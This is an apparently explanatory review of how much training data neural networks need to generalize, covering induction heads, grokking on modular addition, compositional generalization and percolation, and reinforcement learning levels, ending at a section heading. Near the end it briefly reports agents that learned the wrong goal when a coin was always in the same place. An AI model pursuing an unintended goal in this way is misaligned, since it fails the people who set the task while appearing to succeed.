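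Natural text shows the opposite effect of context length, at least when time means the number of training steps. Aoyama and colleagues trained small models on a billion tokens of web text and also examined existing models with up to 7 billion parameters. The step at which induction heads began to form was roughly

570,000 / (*B*<sup>0.37</sup> · *C*<sup>0.62</sup>)

where *B* is the number of sequences per step and *C* is the context length in tokens. Model size made no significant difference. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the context lowers this to about 1,800 steps but raises the amount of text to 60 million tokens. Longer contexts therefore save steps but not data.

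Induction heads did not form within the billion tokens when contexts were 16 tokens or fewer. To separate repetition from context length, the researchers also selected text by how many passages contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the induction heads stronger but had no significant effect on when they began to form. None formed when only 30% of passages contained a repeated pair. The lack of a significant effect on timing partly conflicts with the speedup in the lookup task, although changing the share of passages with repetition is different from repeating the one symbol a network needs.

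### Does copying lead to other in-context abilities?

Few experiments have tested these ideas on natural language, and the models trained for them have at most a few billion parameters. Much of the interest in induction heads comes from a 2022 study by Olsson and colleagues, published on the Transformer Circuits Thread website. They found that induction heads form during a short period of training in which language models also gain most of their in-context learning ability. They measured that ability by how much better a model predicts tokens late in a passage than early ones.

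Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) tested the connection in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* by removing much of the incentive to copy. They trained a billion-parameter model on ordinary text but ignored its loss on any token that completed a pair already seen in the passage. These tokens made up 31.7% of the total. After 5,000 steps, the model repeated random sequences with 13% accuracy, compared with 94% for a normally trained model. Ignoring the loss on the same number of randomly chosen tokens had almost no effect on copying.

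The model could still learn tasks whose answers were not in the prompt, such as naming Egypt's capital after seeing two other countries paired with their capitals. It averaged 19.5% on 34 such tasks, against 20.6% for the normal model. On prompts whose examples did not happen to contain the right answer, it did better than the normal model, at 22.1% against 15.1%. On tokens that copying could not predict, the normal model's use of context showed no sudden improvement during training. The abrupt change that Olsson and colleagues described may therefore mostly reflect copying. This experiment removed the training signal from repetition but left the repetition in the text, so it does not show how a model would develop on text without bursts.

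Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, added repetition instead. Early in training, they mixed in many short strings of random tokens that each appeared twice in a row, then gradually phased them out. In models with 130 million to 1 billion parameters, this increased induction-head activity but did not consistently improve performance on tasks with examples in the prompt. When they disabled the strongest induction heads, performance dropped most in the models trained only on natural text, so the models trained with the added strings relied less on these copying circuits even though they had more of them.

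## How many training examples does grokking require?

A small transformer can learn addition modulo 113 from about 2,000 of the 12,769 possible sums, or 16%. The share needed depends on the training procedure. Networks trained with other procedures have learned the same rule from 12% of the sums, while others have failed to learn a nearly identical rule from 25%.

A network's critical dataset size is the smallest number of training examples from which it generalizes under a given training procedure and budget. Grokking experiments train a network on the same fixed examples thousands of times, whereas most of the in-context learning experiments supplied new sequences at every step.

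### Modular addition

To add two numbers modulo *p*, you divide their sum by *p* and keep the remainder. Modulo 12, as on a clock, 9 + 5 = 2. The numbers run from 0 to *p* − 1, which gives a table of *p*² sums. Researchers train a network on a random part of this table and test it on the rest. Each number is a separate symbol, with no hint of its size or order, so the network has to work out the missing sums from the ones it was shown.

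Power, Burda and colleagues discovered the phenomenon on tables of this kind (*Grokking*, 2022). One transformer, trained on half of the table for division modulo 97, got almost all the training examples right within 1,000 steps but took close to a million steps to do as well on the other half. With larger training sets, accuracy on the unseen examples lagged less behind training accuracy.

"Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets" measured the effect of dataset size on a task with 14,400 possible examples, each combining two rearrangements of five objects. When the training set was around 25–30% of these examples, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to generalize by 40–50%. At that rate, going from 30% to 25% makes generalization take five to eight times as long. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000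 steps.

If the required training time grows exponentially as the dataset shrinks, there is no true threshold. A training budget ten times as large would always lower the smallest workable share of the data by about six percentage points. If the time instead becomes infinite at some dataset size, no budget is enough below that size. Power and colleagues describe the growth as exponential, but Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, interpret the same results as showing faster than exponential growth. Finite experiments can't settle whether a true threshold exists.

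The amount of data needed also depends on the rule behind the table. Power and colleagues found that operations in which the order of the numbers doesn't matter, such as *x* + *y*, tended to need less data than related ones in which it does, such as *x* − *y*. Their networks never learned *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97 within the training budget, even when trained on 95% of the table.

Gu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Mapping the Solution-Set Structure of Grokking on Latin Squares* that no learner can reliably fill in the missing entries of a large random Latin square from any fixed share of the table. A Latin square is a table in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column, as in modular addition. The researchers also scrambled the rows, columns and answers of the addition table modulo 97, which hides the pattern from a human reader but keeps the table's structure.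 In all 30 runs on the scrambled tables, the network memorized the training examples and then generalized. In 24 runs on tables without that structure, test accuracy ended below 0.14%, worse than guessing.

### The data needed to fix a representation

In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) explain the critical size as the smallest amount of data that determines how a network must represent the numbers. They analyze a simple network for ordinary addition, without the wraparound. The network assigns each number *i* an adjustable vector *E*<sub>i</sub>, called an embedding. It adds the embeddings of the two inputs and passes the sum to a decoder, which produces the answer.

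Suppose the training set contains 0 + 3 and 1 + 2. Both have the answer 3, so the decoder must give the same output for both. If the decoder never gives the same output for two different totals, the totals must be equal:

*E*<sub>0</sub> + *E*<sub>3</sub> = *E*<sub>1</sub> + *E*<sub>2</sub>

Every such pair of training examples puts a constraint on the embeddings, and enough constraints force them into an evenly spaced line. Take the numbers 0 to 3, with a single number as each embedding, and train on 0 + 2, 1 + 1, 0 + 3, 1 + 2 and 2 + 2. Besides the constraint above, the two examples with the answer 2 give

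*E*<sub>0</sub> + *E*<sub>2</sub> = 2*E*<sub>1</sub>

If *E*<sub>0</sub> is 5 and *E*<sub>1</sub> is 7, then *E*<sub>2</sub> has to be 9 and *E*<sub>3</sub> has to be 11. The network wasn't trained on 1 + 3, but its total for that sum is 7 + 11 = 18. The total for 2 + 2 is also 18, and the decoder has learned to map 18 to 4, so the network gets 1 + 3 right.

If 1 + 2 is removed from the training set, nothing ties *E*<sub>3</sub> to the other embeddings, and it could just as well be 20. The total for 1 + 3 would then be 27, which the decoder was not trained on. The network still fits all four remaining examples, but without 1 + 2 it does not learn the general rule.

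Fixing the line for *p* numbers takes *p* − 2 independent constraints, which leave only its starting point and spacing free. Liu and colleagues calculated how often a random training set provides enough constraints for ten numbers. The probability rose steeply when the training set included around 40% of the 55 different sums, or 22 examples. In trained networks, the time needed to form the line also changed abruptly at around 40%.

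The theory also explains the delay. Errors in the spacing shrink exponentially, and the slowest one to shrink determines how long generalization takes. More data makes that error shrink faster on average. Below the critical size, at least one error usually doesn't shrink at all, because no constraint acts on it. The theory therefore implies a true threshold that longer training can't overcome.

The 40% figure applies to ten numbers and should fall for larger tables. With *p* numbers, the number of possible sums grows as *p*², but the number of constraints needed grows only as *p*. A well-chosen set of 3*p* − 3 sums can provide all the constraints and include every possible answer. For 100 numbers, that is 297 of the 5,050 sums, or 6%, although a random set would have to be larger.

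The argument doesn't carry over directly to modular addition, where networks tend to arrange the numbers in a circle. Two pairs with the same answer can then have different totals, and the decoder has to treat those totals as equivalent. Varma and colleagues also object that the theory doesn't explain why some networks stop at partial generalization. They think the amount of data usually matters for a different reason.

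### When memorizing costs more than generalizing

Varma and colleagues start with the effect of weight decay. A network lowers its loss by giving the right answers higher scores, which generally takes larger weights, while weight decay keeps shrinking the weights. Training therefore favors circuits that produce high scores from small weights. Varma and colleagues call these circuits efficient and measure the size of a circuit's weights by its weight norm, the square root of the sum of the squared weights.

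A circuit that has learned modular addition works for every sum, so it doesn't need a larger weight norm as examples are added. A memorizing circuit has to store each new example, so its weight norm grows with the training set. If the general circuit needs a norm of 300, for instance, and memorizing needs 0.2 per example, the two are equal at 1,500 examples. Grokking occurs above this size, where the general circuit needs the smaller norm, if the network learns the memorizing circuit faster. The network memorizes first, then gradually shifts to the general circuit.

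To test this, Varma and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 113. They obtained purely memorizing networks by giving the training examples random answers, and almost purely generalizing ones by training on large parts of the addition table. For a given score on the right answer, the memorizing networks had a larger weight norm when trained on more examples, but the generalizing networks did not. Results varied a lot between random seeds, and the most efficient memorizing networks had a smaller weight norm than the generalizing ones.

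The theory also predicts that a network should lose the general rule if its training set becomes small enough, which Varma and colleagues call ungrokking. They trained networks on the full table until they got every sum right, then continued training on a subset. With a small enough subset, accuracy on the removed sums fell from 100% to nearly zero, even though the networks had been trained on those sums earlier and received no conflicting examples. At intermediate sizes, accuracy settled at values in between. The drop occurred at the same subset size for different strengths of weight decay. The theory predicts this because the strength doesn't affect which circuit is more efficient.

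Power and colleagues found that weight decay more than halved the number of examples a network needed to generalize within 100,000 steps, compared with most other training methods. That number depends partly on speed, and weight decay makes generalization faster. Varma and colleagues measured where networks end up after much longer training, so the two findings don't conflict.

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient, so a network might end up with a mixture of them. Varma and colleagues call this semi-grokking and found it harder to demonstrate. They trained 200 networks from random weights on 1,500 to 2,050 examples. At least six ended up generalizing only partially, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at intermediate accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing fully. One network trained on 1,532 examples reached 55% after 8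 million epochs and 100% after 18 million. The researchers suspect that many of the semi-grokked networks would have generalized fully with more training.

The two experiments give different critical sizes. Networks trained from random weights reached a test accuracy of about 70% with around 2,000 examples, while networks that started with the general rule kept that accuracy with only 800 to 1,000. If the critical size depended only on the most efficient circuits, the starting point would make no difference. Varma and colleagues conclude that a single critical size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

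The theory is also incomplete because grokking can occur without weight decay. Varma and colleagues suggest that training itself favors efficient circuits to some extent, and that weight decay adds to this effect. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) supports a related idea with a mathematical analysis of two-layer networks, in which each hidden unit climbs toward a peak in a landscape shaped by the training data. With enough data, there are peaks at features that generalize, which for modular addition are waves of a single frequency. With too little data, the units end up at peaks that help only with the training examples.

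### Fixed features and learned features

In *Why Do You Grok?*, Mohamadi, Li and colleagues (2024) explain the role of dataset size through changes in a network's internal features. Early in training, these features hardly change, and the network behaves like a kernel machine. Later, the network learns new features that let it generalize from far less data than a kernel machine needs.

The argument about fixed features relies on symmetry. Ordinary training treats the numbers as interchangeable symbols, so a network learns a scrambled addition table exactly as easily as the original. A kernel machine with *n* training examples predicts with a weighted sum of *n* fixed functions, one for each example. To do well on addition, it must do equally well on average over all scrambled versions of the table. These versions differ so much that *n* functions can't approximate them all unless *n* is at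 least a constant fraction of the *p*² sums.

Mohamadi and colleagues also proved that a fixed-feature network can fit its training set perfectly. This explains why a network can memorize early on without generalizing.

They proved that networks that learn features can generalize from fewer examples. A two-layer network generalizes from on the order of *p*<sup>5/3</sup> examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, if it fits them by a wide margin without using any large weights. That is a share of the table on the order of *p*<sup>−1/3</sup>, which shrinks as the table grows.

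Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, lowered the requirement further by changing the network. They replaced the usual activation function, which each hidden unit applies to its input, with a sine wave. Because sine waves repeat, two hidden units can compute modular addition exactly. A sine network with a fixed number of units needs only about *p* examples, again apart from logarithmic factors. Standard training methods can't do much better, because they can't distinguish between answers that never appeared in training.

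The proofs don't give exact numbers of examples, but they show how differently the requirements grow. This table sets the unknown constants to 1 and uses a quarter of all sums as an example of a constant share:

| *p* | All sums | A quarter of all sums | *p*<sup>5/3</sup> | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 | 12,769 | 3,192 | 2,641 | 113 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 25,000,000 | 4,641,589 | 10,000 |

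For the small tables that most experiments use, a quarter of all sums is close to *p*<sup>5/3</sup>, so testing one value of *p* can't show whether the number of examples needed grows as a fixed fraction of the table or as *p*<sup>5/3</sup>. Mohamadi and colleagues trained networks on tables of several sizes, and the number needed was consistent with *p*<sup>5/3</sup>. They also found that features changed little until a network had fitted its training set, and then changed drastically. Starting with much smaller weights forces a network to learn features before it can memorize. This removed the delay before generalization but made training slower.

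The theory has gaps. The data requirement for fixed features concerns the squared error, but a network can have a large squared error and still rank the right answer first every time. The *p*<sup>5/3</sup> result gives a sufficient amount of data, but doesn't show that a network with less must fail.

Gu and colleagues proved a related result for networks that fit their training examples with the smallest possible weight norm, which is roughly where weight decay should eventually lead. For addition and similar operations, every such network trained on a fixed share of the table, even 1%, gets nearly all the missing entries right once the table is large enough. If the critical share stayed at 25% for ever larger tables, it would therefore have to be because training doesn't reach the smallest norm.

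### Critical sizes for text

*Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (Zhu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) looks for critical data sizes in text classification as well as modular addition. It defines the critical size as the smallest number of training examples with which a network fits its training set and reaches a chosen test accuracy.

On addition modulo 113, a one-layer transformer didn't reach 50% test accuracy with 1,000 or 1,500 training examples. With about 2,000, it memorized the training set within 500 steps but took around 3,500 to generalize. As the training set grew further, the time to generalize fell to about 500 steps, and the delay between memorizing and generalizing disappeared.

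They then trained small transformers to tell positive from negative reviews in the IMDB and Yelp datasets. To delay the rise in test accuracy, they used starting weights ten times as large as usual and weak weight decay, a method adapted from *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022). On IMDB, test accuracy stayed near 50% for about 350,000 steps before jumping to 87%.

The effect of dataset size was much more gradual. On IMDB, test accuracy rose from about 67% to 80% as the training set grew. On Yelp, cutting the data to a tenth lowered accuracy by only about five percentage points. Zhu and colleagues still describe these changes as transitions at a critical dataset size, which they found to be larger for larger models. But under their definition, any curve that rises steadily past the chosen accuracy has a critical size. The text results therefore show a sudden change over training time,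 which depended on unusual starting weights, and a gradual crossover as the amount of data increased.

### Grokking below the critical size

*When Data Falls Short* (Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi, 2025) tested whether the critical size depends on the data alone or can be lowered by changing the training. It used distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match the output probabilities of a trained "teacher" as well as the right answers. The teacher had learned addition modulo 113 from 35% of its addition table, and the student had to learn addition modulo 107.

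Without the teacher, the student generalized from 30% of its table but not from 25% or less. With 20%, it failed even after 30,000 iterations. With the teacher's help, it quickly generalized from the same 20%, with or without weight decay.

However, the student received more information than its own examples contained. Addition gives the same result modulo 107 and modulo 113 whenever two numbers add up to less than 107, which is true of about half the student's table. The teacher was also trained on almost 4,500 sums of its own. The experiment shows that a network can generalize from fewer examples with help from a related task, but not that 20% of the table would have been enough by itself.

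Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi also argue against explanations based on weight norm, because the student's norm kept rising as it generalized. This is weaker evidence against circuit efficiency than it may seem, because efficiency is the score a circuit produces for a given norm, and the total norm can rise if the scores rise too. The success without weight decay is a bigger problem for the theory, though Varma and colleagues had already acknowledged it.

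*Let Me Grok for You* (2025) sped up generalization without a second task. It trained a small, weak network on the available data and gave its embeddings to a larger network, which then generalized sooner. In the same paper, accuracy on new sums in addition modulo 113 rose suddenly during training when each number was an unrelated symbol, but gradually when the inputs represented numbers as binary digits or waves. These results concern the speed of learning, but a faster method also reduces the data needed within a fixed amount of training.

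Even without extra help, different procedures give different critical sizes for nearly the same table:

| Training procedure | Examples | Share of table | Result on other sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Started with the general rule (Varma and colleagues) | 800–1,000 | 6–8% | About 70% correct |
| Random start, one run of 18 million epochs (Varma and colleagues) | 1,532 | 12% | 100% correct |
| Random start, about 3,500 steps (Zhu and colleagues) | 2,000 | 16% | About 100% correct |
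| Random start, 30,000 iterations, modulo 107 (Singh and colleagues) | 2,290 | 20% | No generalization |
| Same, with a teacher (Singh and colleagues) | 2,290 | 20% | Generalization |

Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi call generalization "impossible" below 25% of the table, but the other results contradict this as a general claim. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) uses 20% of the table modulo 97 as its standard setting, because networks trained on more data generalized without the delay under study.

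No procedure can complete a random table, and a network that treats all answers as interchangeable needs on the order of *p* examples. The critical sizes in these experiments are well above that minimum, and much of the difference seems to come from how hard the general rule is to find. Varma and colleagues found direct evidence of this on small training sets. Networks that started with the general rule always ended with a lower training loss than networks that started from random weights. With 800 to 1,000 examples, the lower-loss solution still generalized to most of the table, but training from random weights did not find it.

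## What share of concept combinations must a network see before it can form new ones?

The necessary share varies from network to network. Image classifiers trained from scratch had to see more than three quarters of the combinations before they recognized most new ones reliably. In an idealized theory, by contrast, the necessary share shrinks towards zero as the number of concepts grows. The choice of combinations in the training data can also matter. Accuracy often improves gradually as the share increases.

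Compositional generalization is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, such as red squares after training on red circles and blue squares. In a grid of colors and shapes, coverage is the share of cells that appear in the training data, and the remaining cells are the new combinations.

### How links between concepts spread

Percolation theory studies when scattered links join into one large cluster. For training data, each entity and each property is a dot, and a link joins any two that appear together in the data.

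Suppose the training text mentions a cat that sleeps, a cat that runs and a dog that runs. Because cats and dogs both run, a learner might guess that dogs sleep too, following the links from "dog" to "runs" to "cat" to "sleeps". The text also mentions a horse that eats, a horse that jumps and a cow that jumps. These six links form two separate clusters, each with two animals and two actions. The learner can reach all four pairs within each cluster, or 8 of the 16 possible pairs. If the text also mentions a dog that eats, the clusters merge and the learner can reach all 16 pairs.

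In a large grid with random links, many such mergers happen close together. Let there be *E* entities and *K* properties, and let *p* be the chance that any given pair is linked. An entity reached through one link leads on to about *pK* properties, and each of those leads to about *pE* entities. Two steps therefore multiply the number of entities reached by *p*²*EK*. If this number is below 1, the chain soon dies out. If it is above 1, the chain can keep growing until it takes in a sizable part of the grid. The threshold is the point where it equals 1:

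*p*<sub>c</sub> = 1 / √(*EK*)

Since the grid has *EK* cells, this corresponds to √(*EK*) links. With 10 entities and 1,000 properties, the threshold is 100 links, or 1% of the cells. With 100 entities and 10,000 properties, it is 1,000 links, or 0.1% of the cells. The transition becomes sharper as the grid grows, but even in an infinite grid the largest cluster grows steadily from zero above the threshold, so the curve has a kink rather than a jump.

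### Percolation in an artificial language

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* tested this idea on an artificial language with 900 entities and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. Any property could describe any entity in the same class, but the training sentences used only 15% of these pairs. A two-layer transformer learned to write sentences, unscramble them and build them around given words. The researchers checked its sentences for grammar and for whether the properties suited the entities.

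The model learned the grammar within about 100 training steps. At around 1,000 steps, it suddenly began to combine subjects, verbs and objects correctly, but its score for matching descriptive properties to entities was still only slightly above chance (10%). That score began to climb after several thousand steps and eventually reached 30–35%. The researchers estimated that a model relying on memorized pairs could score at most 20%, so this model must have inferred some pairs it had never seen.

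They then varied the number of properties, *K*, from 14,800 to 38,800. If the model improves when the links percolate, the delay before the transition should grow in proportion to √*K*, which is a factor of 1.6 over this range, compared with 2.6 if it grew in proportion to *K*. The scores for matching properties to entities fitted the square root best. This supports percolation, but the range is narrow, and the researchers had to rescale the height of some curves before they lined up. For unscrambling, the delay grew as *K*<sup>1.5</sup>, and with twice as many entities the exponent was close to 2. The researchers cannot explain these exponents.

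The theory also poorly predicts where the transition occurs. For 900 entities and 18,000 properties, it predicts a threshold of about 4,000 linked pairs. Each training step contained 128 sentences, about a quarter of which described an entity, so the model would have seen 4,000 pairs after about 130 steps. Its matching started to improve much later. One possible reason is that 4,000 links leave most of the 18,000 properties without any link, so even a large cluster would exclude them. The model may also need to see a pair several times before it learns the link.

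Every step used new sentences, so the amount of data and the training time increased together. The experiment therefore can't show which caused the transition.

### When several skills multiply

An ability that requires several skills can appear suddenly without any percolation. Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, studied this in diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. The images showed circles or triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The model trained on four of the eight combinations: large red circles and the three combinations that differ from them in one respect. It learned to draw combinations one change away from the training set at around 20 epochs, and small blue triangles, which are two changes away, at around 40.

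The researchers scored each image by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, size and color were right. For small blue triangles, the model learned color last, which kept the score low. For example, if shape and size are each right 95% of the time but color only 5%, the product is 4.5%, although the average of the three is 65%. When color also reaches 95%, the product jumps to 86%.

Okawa and colleagues also described the effect with a simple formula. Suppose a model has a fixed chance *p* of learning each skill at every step, independently of the others, and never forgets one. The probability that it has learned all *n* skills after *t* steps is

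(1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*t*</sup>)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 10%, this gives:

| Steps | One skill | Three skills | Ten skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 7% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 65% | 28% | 1.4% |
| 20 | 88% | 68% | 27% |
| 40 | 99% | 96% | 86% |

Reaching a probability of 90% takes about 22 times as many steps as reaching 10% for a single skill, but less than three times as many for a combination of ten skills. Harder combinations don't take much longer to learn. The probability passes 50% after 7 steps for one skill, 15 for three and 26 for ten.

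These changes happen over training time. Okawa and colleagues also varied the data by changing the number of training images of a single combination from 0 to 300. About ten images of large blue circles were enough for the model to start learning to change an object's color. It needed more images of large red triangles to start learning to change an object's shape.

Another experiment also used four combinations, but the only small objects in them were blue triangles. When asked for small circles, the model drew small triangles, and further training on the missing combinations did not fix this. Coverage can't explain the failure, because it was 50% in both training sets. Simple connectivity can't explain it either. Of the 12 possible pairs of values from different attributes, such as "small" and "triangle", the training set that failed contained ten and the successful one only nine, and in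 both sets the pairs linked all the values together. But only the successful set had examples that differed in size alone.

### Telling the two explanations apart

An ability may appear suddenly because it requires several skills whose success rates multiply. If so, scoring the skills separately should reveal smoother progress or show which skill the model learned last, and the number of entities and properties should matter only if it changes how fast the model learns a skill. Percolation predicts a bend even in the score for a single skill, such as matching one property to one entity, and predicts that the bend will shift in proportion to √(*EK*). Both effects appeared in the artificial language, which favors percolation for that skill. Unscrambling also requires grammar and word order, so multiplying success rates could explain why it improves later, but not why its delay grows so steeply.

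Percolation also implies that a learner relying only on links can never infer a pair that no chain of links connects. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) examined a similar limit in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*. Each input had three tokens. The first two determined a hidden intermediate value, and that value and the third token together determined the answer. The researchers filled the lookup tables for both steps at random, so a network had no other pattern to use.

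If two openings lead to the same hidden value, they are interchangeable. A network can learn this from training examples in which both openings precede the same third token and give the same answer. Each such pair of examples is evidence that one opening can replace the other in new inputs.

With 50 possible tokens, 5,000 training examples (4% of the 125,000 possible inputs) were enough to connect every test input made of familiar parts to the training data. But a single piece of evidence for a substitution was not always enough for the network to answer correctly. The accuracy of a GPT-2-style transformer trained on 10,000 examples depended strongly on the amount of evidence for each substitution, and inputs with little evidence improved late, even over 50,000 epochs. Accuracy stayed at chance on inputs outside the reach of these substitutions, which was unavoidable because the missing table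 entries were random.

In this task, being connected makes generalization possible but doesn't guarantee it. Chang and colleagues increased the network's size from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but the amount of data needed still grew at about the same rate with the number of tokens. Training the network to write out intermediate steps reduced the amount of data needed.

### Combining examples in modular arithmetic

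Some networks can solve new tasks without linking them to old ones. He, Doshi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to grok*, trained transformers on tasks of the form

*z* = *ax* + *by* (mod 29)

Each task had its own hidden values of *a* and *b*, giving a grid of 29 × 29 = 841 tasks. The network had to work out from solved examples in the prompt which arithmetic table applied, whereas the grokking experiments used only one table.

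The researchers held back some tasks from training, and some inputs within each task. Depending on the number of training tasks and the share of inputs shown, the networks could handle new tasks, new inputs, both, or neither. Six-layer networks solved new tasks when they had trained on at least 256 tasks (30% of the grid). Their accuracy on the training tasks fell at the same time, which He and colleagues say is because the networks could no longer store every task.

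The threshold depended on when training stopped. With 256 tasks, the six-layer network first learned to solve new tasks and then lost much of this ability, as in the earlier experiments on transient in-context learning. With the same number of tasks, a four-layer network kept more of the ability to the end of training, and a two-layer network failed on new tasks. The choice of tasks also mattered. The researchers selected tasks in groups of four that formed rectangles in the grid, and put equal numbers of examples from every task in each batch. When they sampled batches at random instead, the networks did not learn any tasks.

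He and colleagues identified two methods the networks used to solve new tasks. If *a* and *b* are both 6 and the prompt shows that the input (1, 2) gives 18, the network can double this example to find that (2, 4) gives 36, which is 7 modulo 29. This works only if the new input is a multiple of one in the prompt. The more general method combines several examples. If the prompt also shows that (1, 0) gives 6, adding the two examples gives 24 for the input (2, 2). The four-layer network learned to combine examples, but the two-layer network mostly relied on multiples.

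Neither method needs a chain of links between training tasks. In a 29 × 29 grid, the percolation threshold would be about 29 tasks, far below 256. The observed threshold therefore looks more like the one for in-context regression, where training on many tasks makes memorization harder and favors a general method.

### Combining stored facts

In two-hop reasoning, a model has to combine two facts stored in its weights. If it has learned who Barack's wife is and when she was born, it should be able to complete the sentence "Barack's wife was born in". In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on invented facts of this kind. The training data included all the single facts and some of the two-hop facts that follow from them, which the researchers call inferred facts.

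In one run, the ratio of inferred to single facts was 7.2. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but at that point it got at most 9.2% of new inferred facts right. It got almost all of them right after about 50 times as many steps. With a ratio of 18, accuracy on new inferred facts reached 96.7% before the network had finished fitting its training data.

Wang and colleagues then increased the number of entities while keeping the ratio at 9. With the larger dataset, generalization still lagged behind memorization by about the same number of epochs. They conclude that grokking depends on the distribution of the data, not on a critical dataset size.

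The ratio is closely related to coverage, the share of possible two-step combinations that appear in the training data. Each entity had 20 facts, and the researchers set aside 5% of all facts for a separate test, which left about 19 possible second steps for each remaining fact. A ratio of 7.2 therefore means about 38% coverage, and a ratio of 18 means about 95%. Adding entities at a fixed ratio makes the dataset larger without changing coverage, so this experiment can separate the effects of the two.

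Higher coverage made generalization faster, but the experiment did not find a minimum coverage for generalization. Wang and colleagues explain the speed by counting what the network has to store. A memorizing circuit stores all the single facts and all the inferred facts, so at a ratio of 9 inferred facts to each single fact, it needs 10 entries per single fact. The general circuit needs at most two, because it looks up the first fact in its lower layers and the second in its upper layers. By this count, the general circuit stores less at any ratio above 1, and weight decay favors it more strongly as the ratio rises. *Grokking in the Wild* (2025), which applied the idea to real-world facts, describes a minimum ratio for generalization, but it calls such thresholds approximate and dependent on the architecture.

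Even with high coverage, the network failed to combine facts that it had seen only individually, after 2 million training steps. Measurements inside the network suggest that it stores a fact in its upper layers only if that fact has served as the second step of a training example, so these facts are missing from the layers that carry out that step. This limit depends on the task, because networks trained to compare the attributes of two entities did generalize to facts they had seen only individually.

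The researchers expected that sharing memory between layers would help networks combine facts. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) studied transformers that reuse the same parameters in different layers, and reports that even after grokking they handled new facts less well than expected. It also found that networks used the same reasoning path for familiar combinations before and after grokking. This suggests that grokking connects stored facts to an existing path, whereas Wang and colleagues describe the second half of the circuit as forming gradually during grokking.

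### Coverage or dataset size in image models

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) compared the effects of coverage and dataset size. They trained image classifiers to recognize two attributes at once, such as a digit's color and identity, and tested them on combinations missing from the training images.

In one experiment, each attribute had three values, and each value appeared in only one combination. Using four times as many images of these combinations barely helped, and accuracy was still 60–80% lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. This was an especially hard test because each color always came with the same digit or shape, so the network could use either attribute to predict both labels. But digit recognition was also about 78% worse on new combinations when each value appeared in two of its three possible combinations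 (67% coverage), even though these combinations could link all the values into one cluster.

With more values per attribute, the researchers could vary coverage over a wider range. Below about 10% coverage, accuracy on new combinations was no better than chance. Between 25% and 75%, it reached 60–80%, and above 75% it exceeded 90% on most datasets. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases in the networks' internal features, but accuracy rose steadily, so the change is a crossover rather than a sharp transition. Networks may need more coverage than these results suggest, because the researchers chose the best version of each network by its accuracy on the test combinations.

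At high coverage, the networks' features became approximately additive, so the features for a red square were roughly a "red" part plus a "square" part. The researchers proved that if features are perfectly additive and the parts are sufficiently independent, a classifier needs only two combinations per value to handle all the others. For 100 colors and 100 shapes, that is 200 of 10,000 combinations, or 2%, which is close to the 199 links needed to join 200 values into a single cluster. However, networks trained from scratch needed much higher coverage to develop additive features.

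Large pretrained image models such as CLIP and DINOv2 represented a combination of concepts partly as the sum of a separate component for each concept. When the training data included only two combinations for each concept value, the best model recognized some attributes with over 90% accuracy but did worse on others. Pretraining helped, but accuracy on new combinations still improved as the training data covered a larger share of the possible combinations.

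### What counts as a new combination in language?

In language, how much the training data covers depends on which differences between sentences a learner ignores. If a noun appears only as a subject in the training data, its use as an object is new unless the learner treats the two positions alike. Maeda, Seiller and Oseki (2026), in *Compositional Generalization via Structural Identification in a Category-Theoretic Framework*, measured this for COGS, a test in which models translate sentences into logical formulas. They checked which test sentences the training data supported under different assumptions, without training a model.

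If a learner keeps every distinction, the training data supports only 26% of the test sentences. If it ignores a phrase's position and role, such as subject or object, the share rises to 69%. If it also treats words of the same class as interchangeable, the share rises to 96%. Earlier models had low accuracy even on some types of sentences that the training data supported, so missing combinations were not the only obstacle.

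Training data can also show a model which combinations are equivalent. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) reports that adding equivalent compositions to the fine-tuning data significantly improved models' predictions of program outputs on LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark.

A learner still needs suitable assumptions to fill in the combinations it hasn't seen. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *A General Theory for Compositional Generalization* that, under mild conditions, no learning method is better than another at finding the right rule when averaged over all possible rules for combining concepts. The same share of combinations can therefore be enough for one pairing of learner and rule and too little for another.

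## How many training environments does a reinforcement learning agent need to generalize?

In simple video games, reinforcement learning agents needed between about 4,000 and 64,000 training levels before they played new levels nearly as well as familiar ones. Their scores on new levels rose gradually as training levels were added, with no sharp threshold. How the levels differed also mattered. Agents trained on 100,000 levels still learned the wrong goal when the coin they had to collect was always in the same place.

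In reinforcement learning, an agent is a program that acts and earns rewards. In a video game, a level is one fixed layout of walls, enemies and goals. Researchers can get an almost unlimited supply of levels through procedural generation, in which a program builds them from random numbers. An agent produces its own training data by playing, so it can play one level millions of times and take a slightly different path each time. But the layout never changes, so the agent can succeed by memorizing moves that work there. The level therefore counts as one environment however often the agent plays it.

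### Level counts in CoinRun and Procgen

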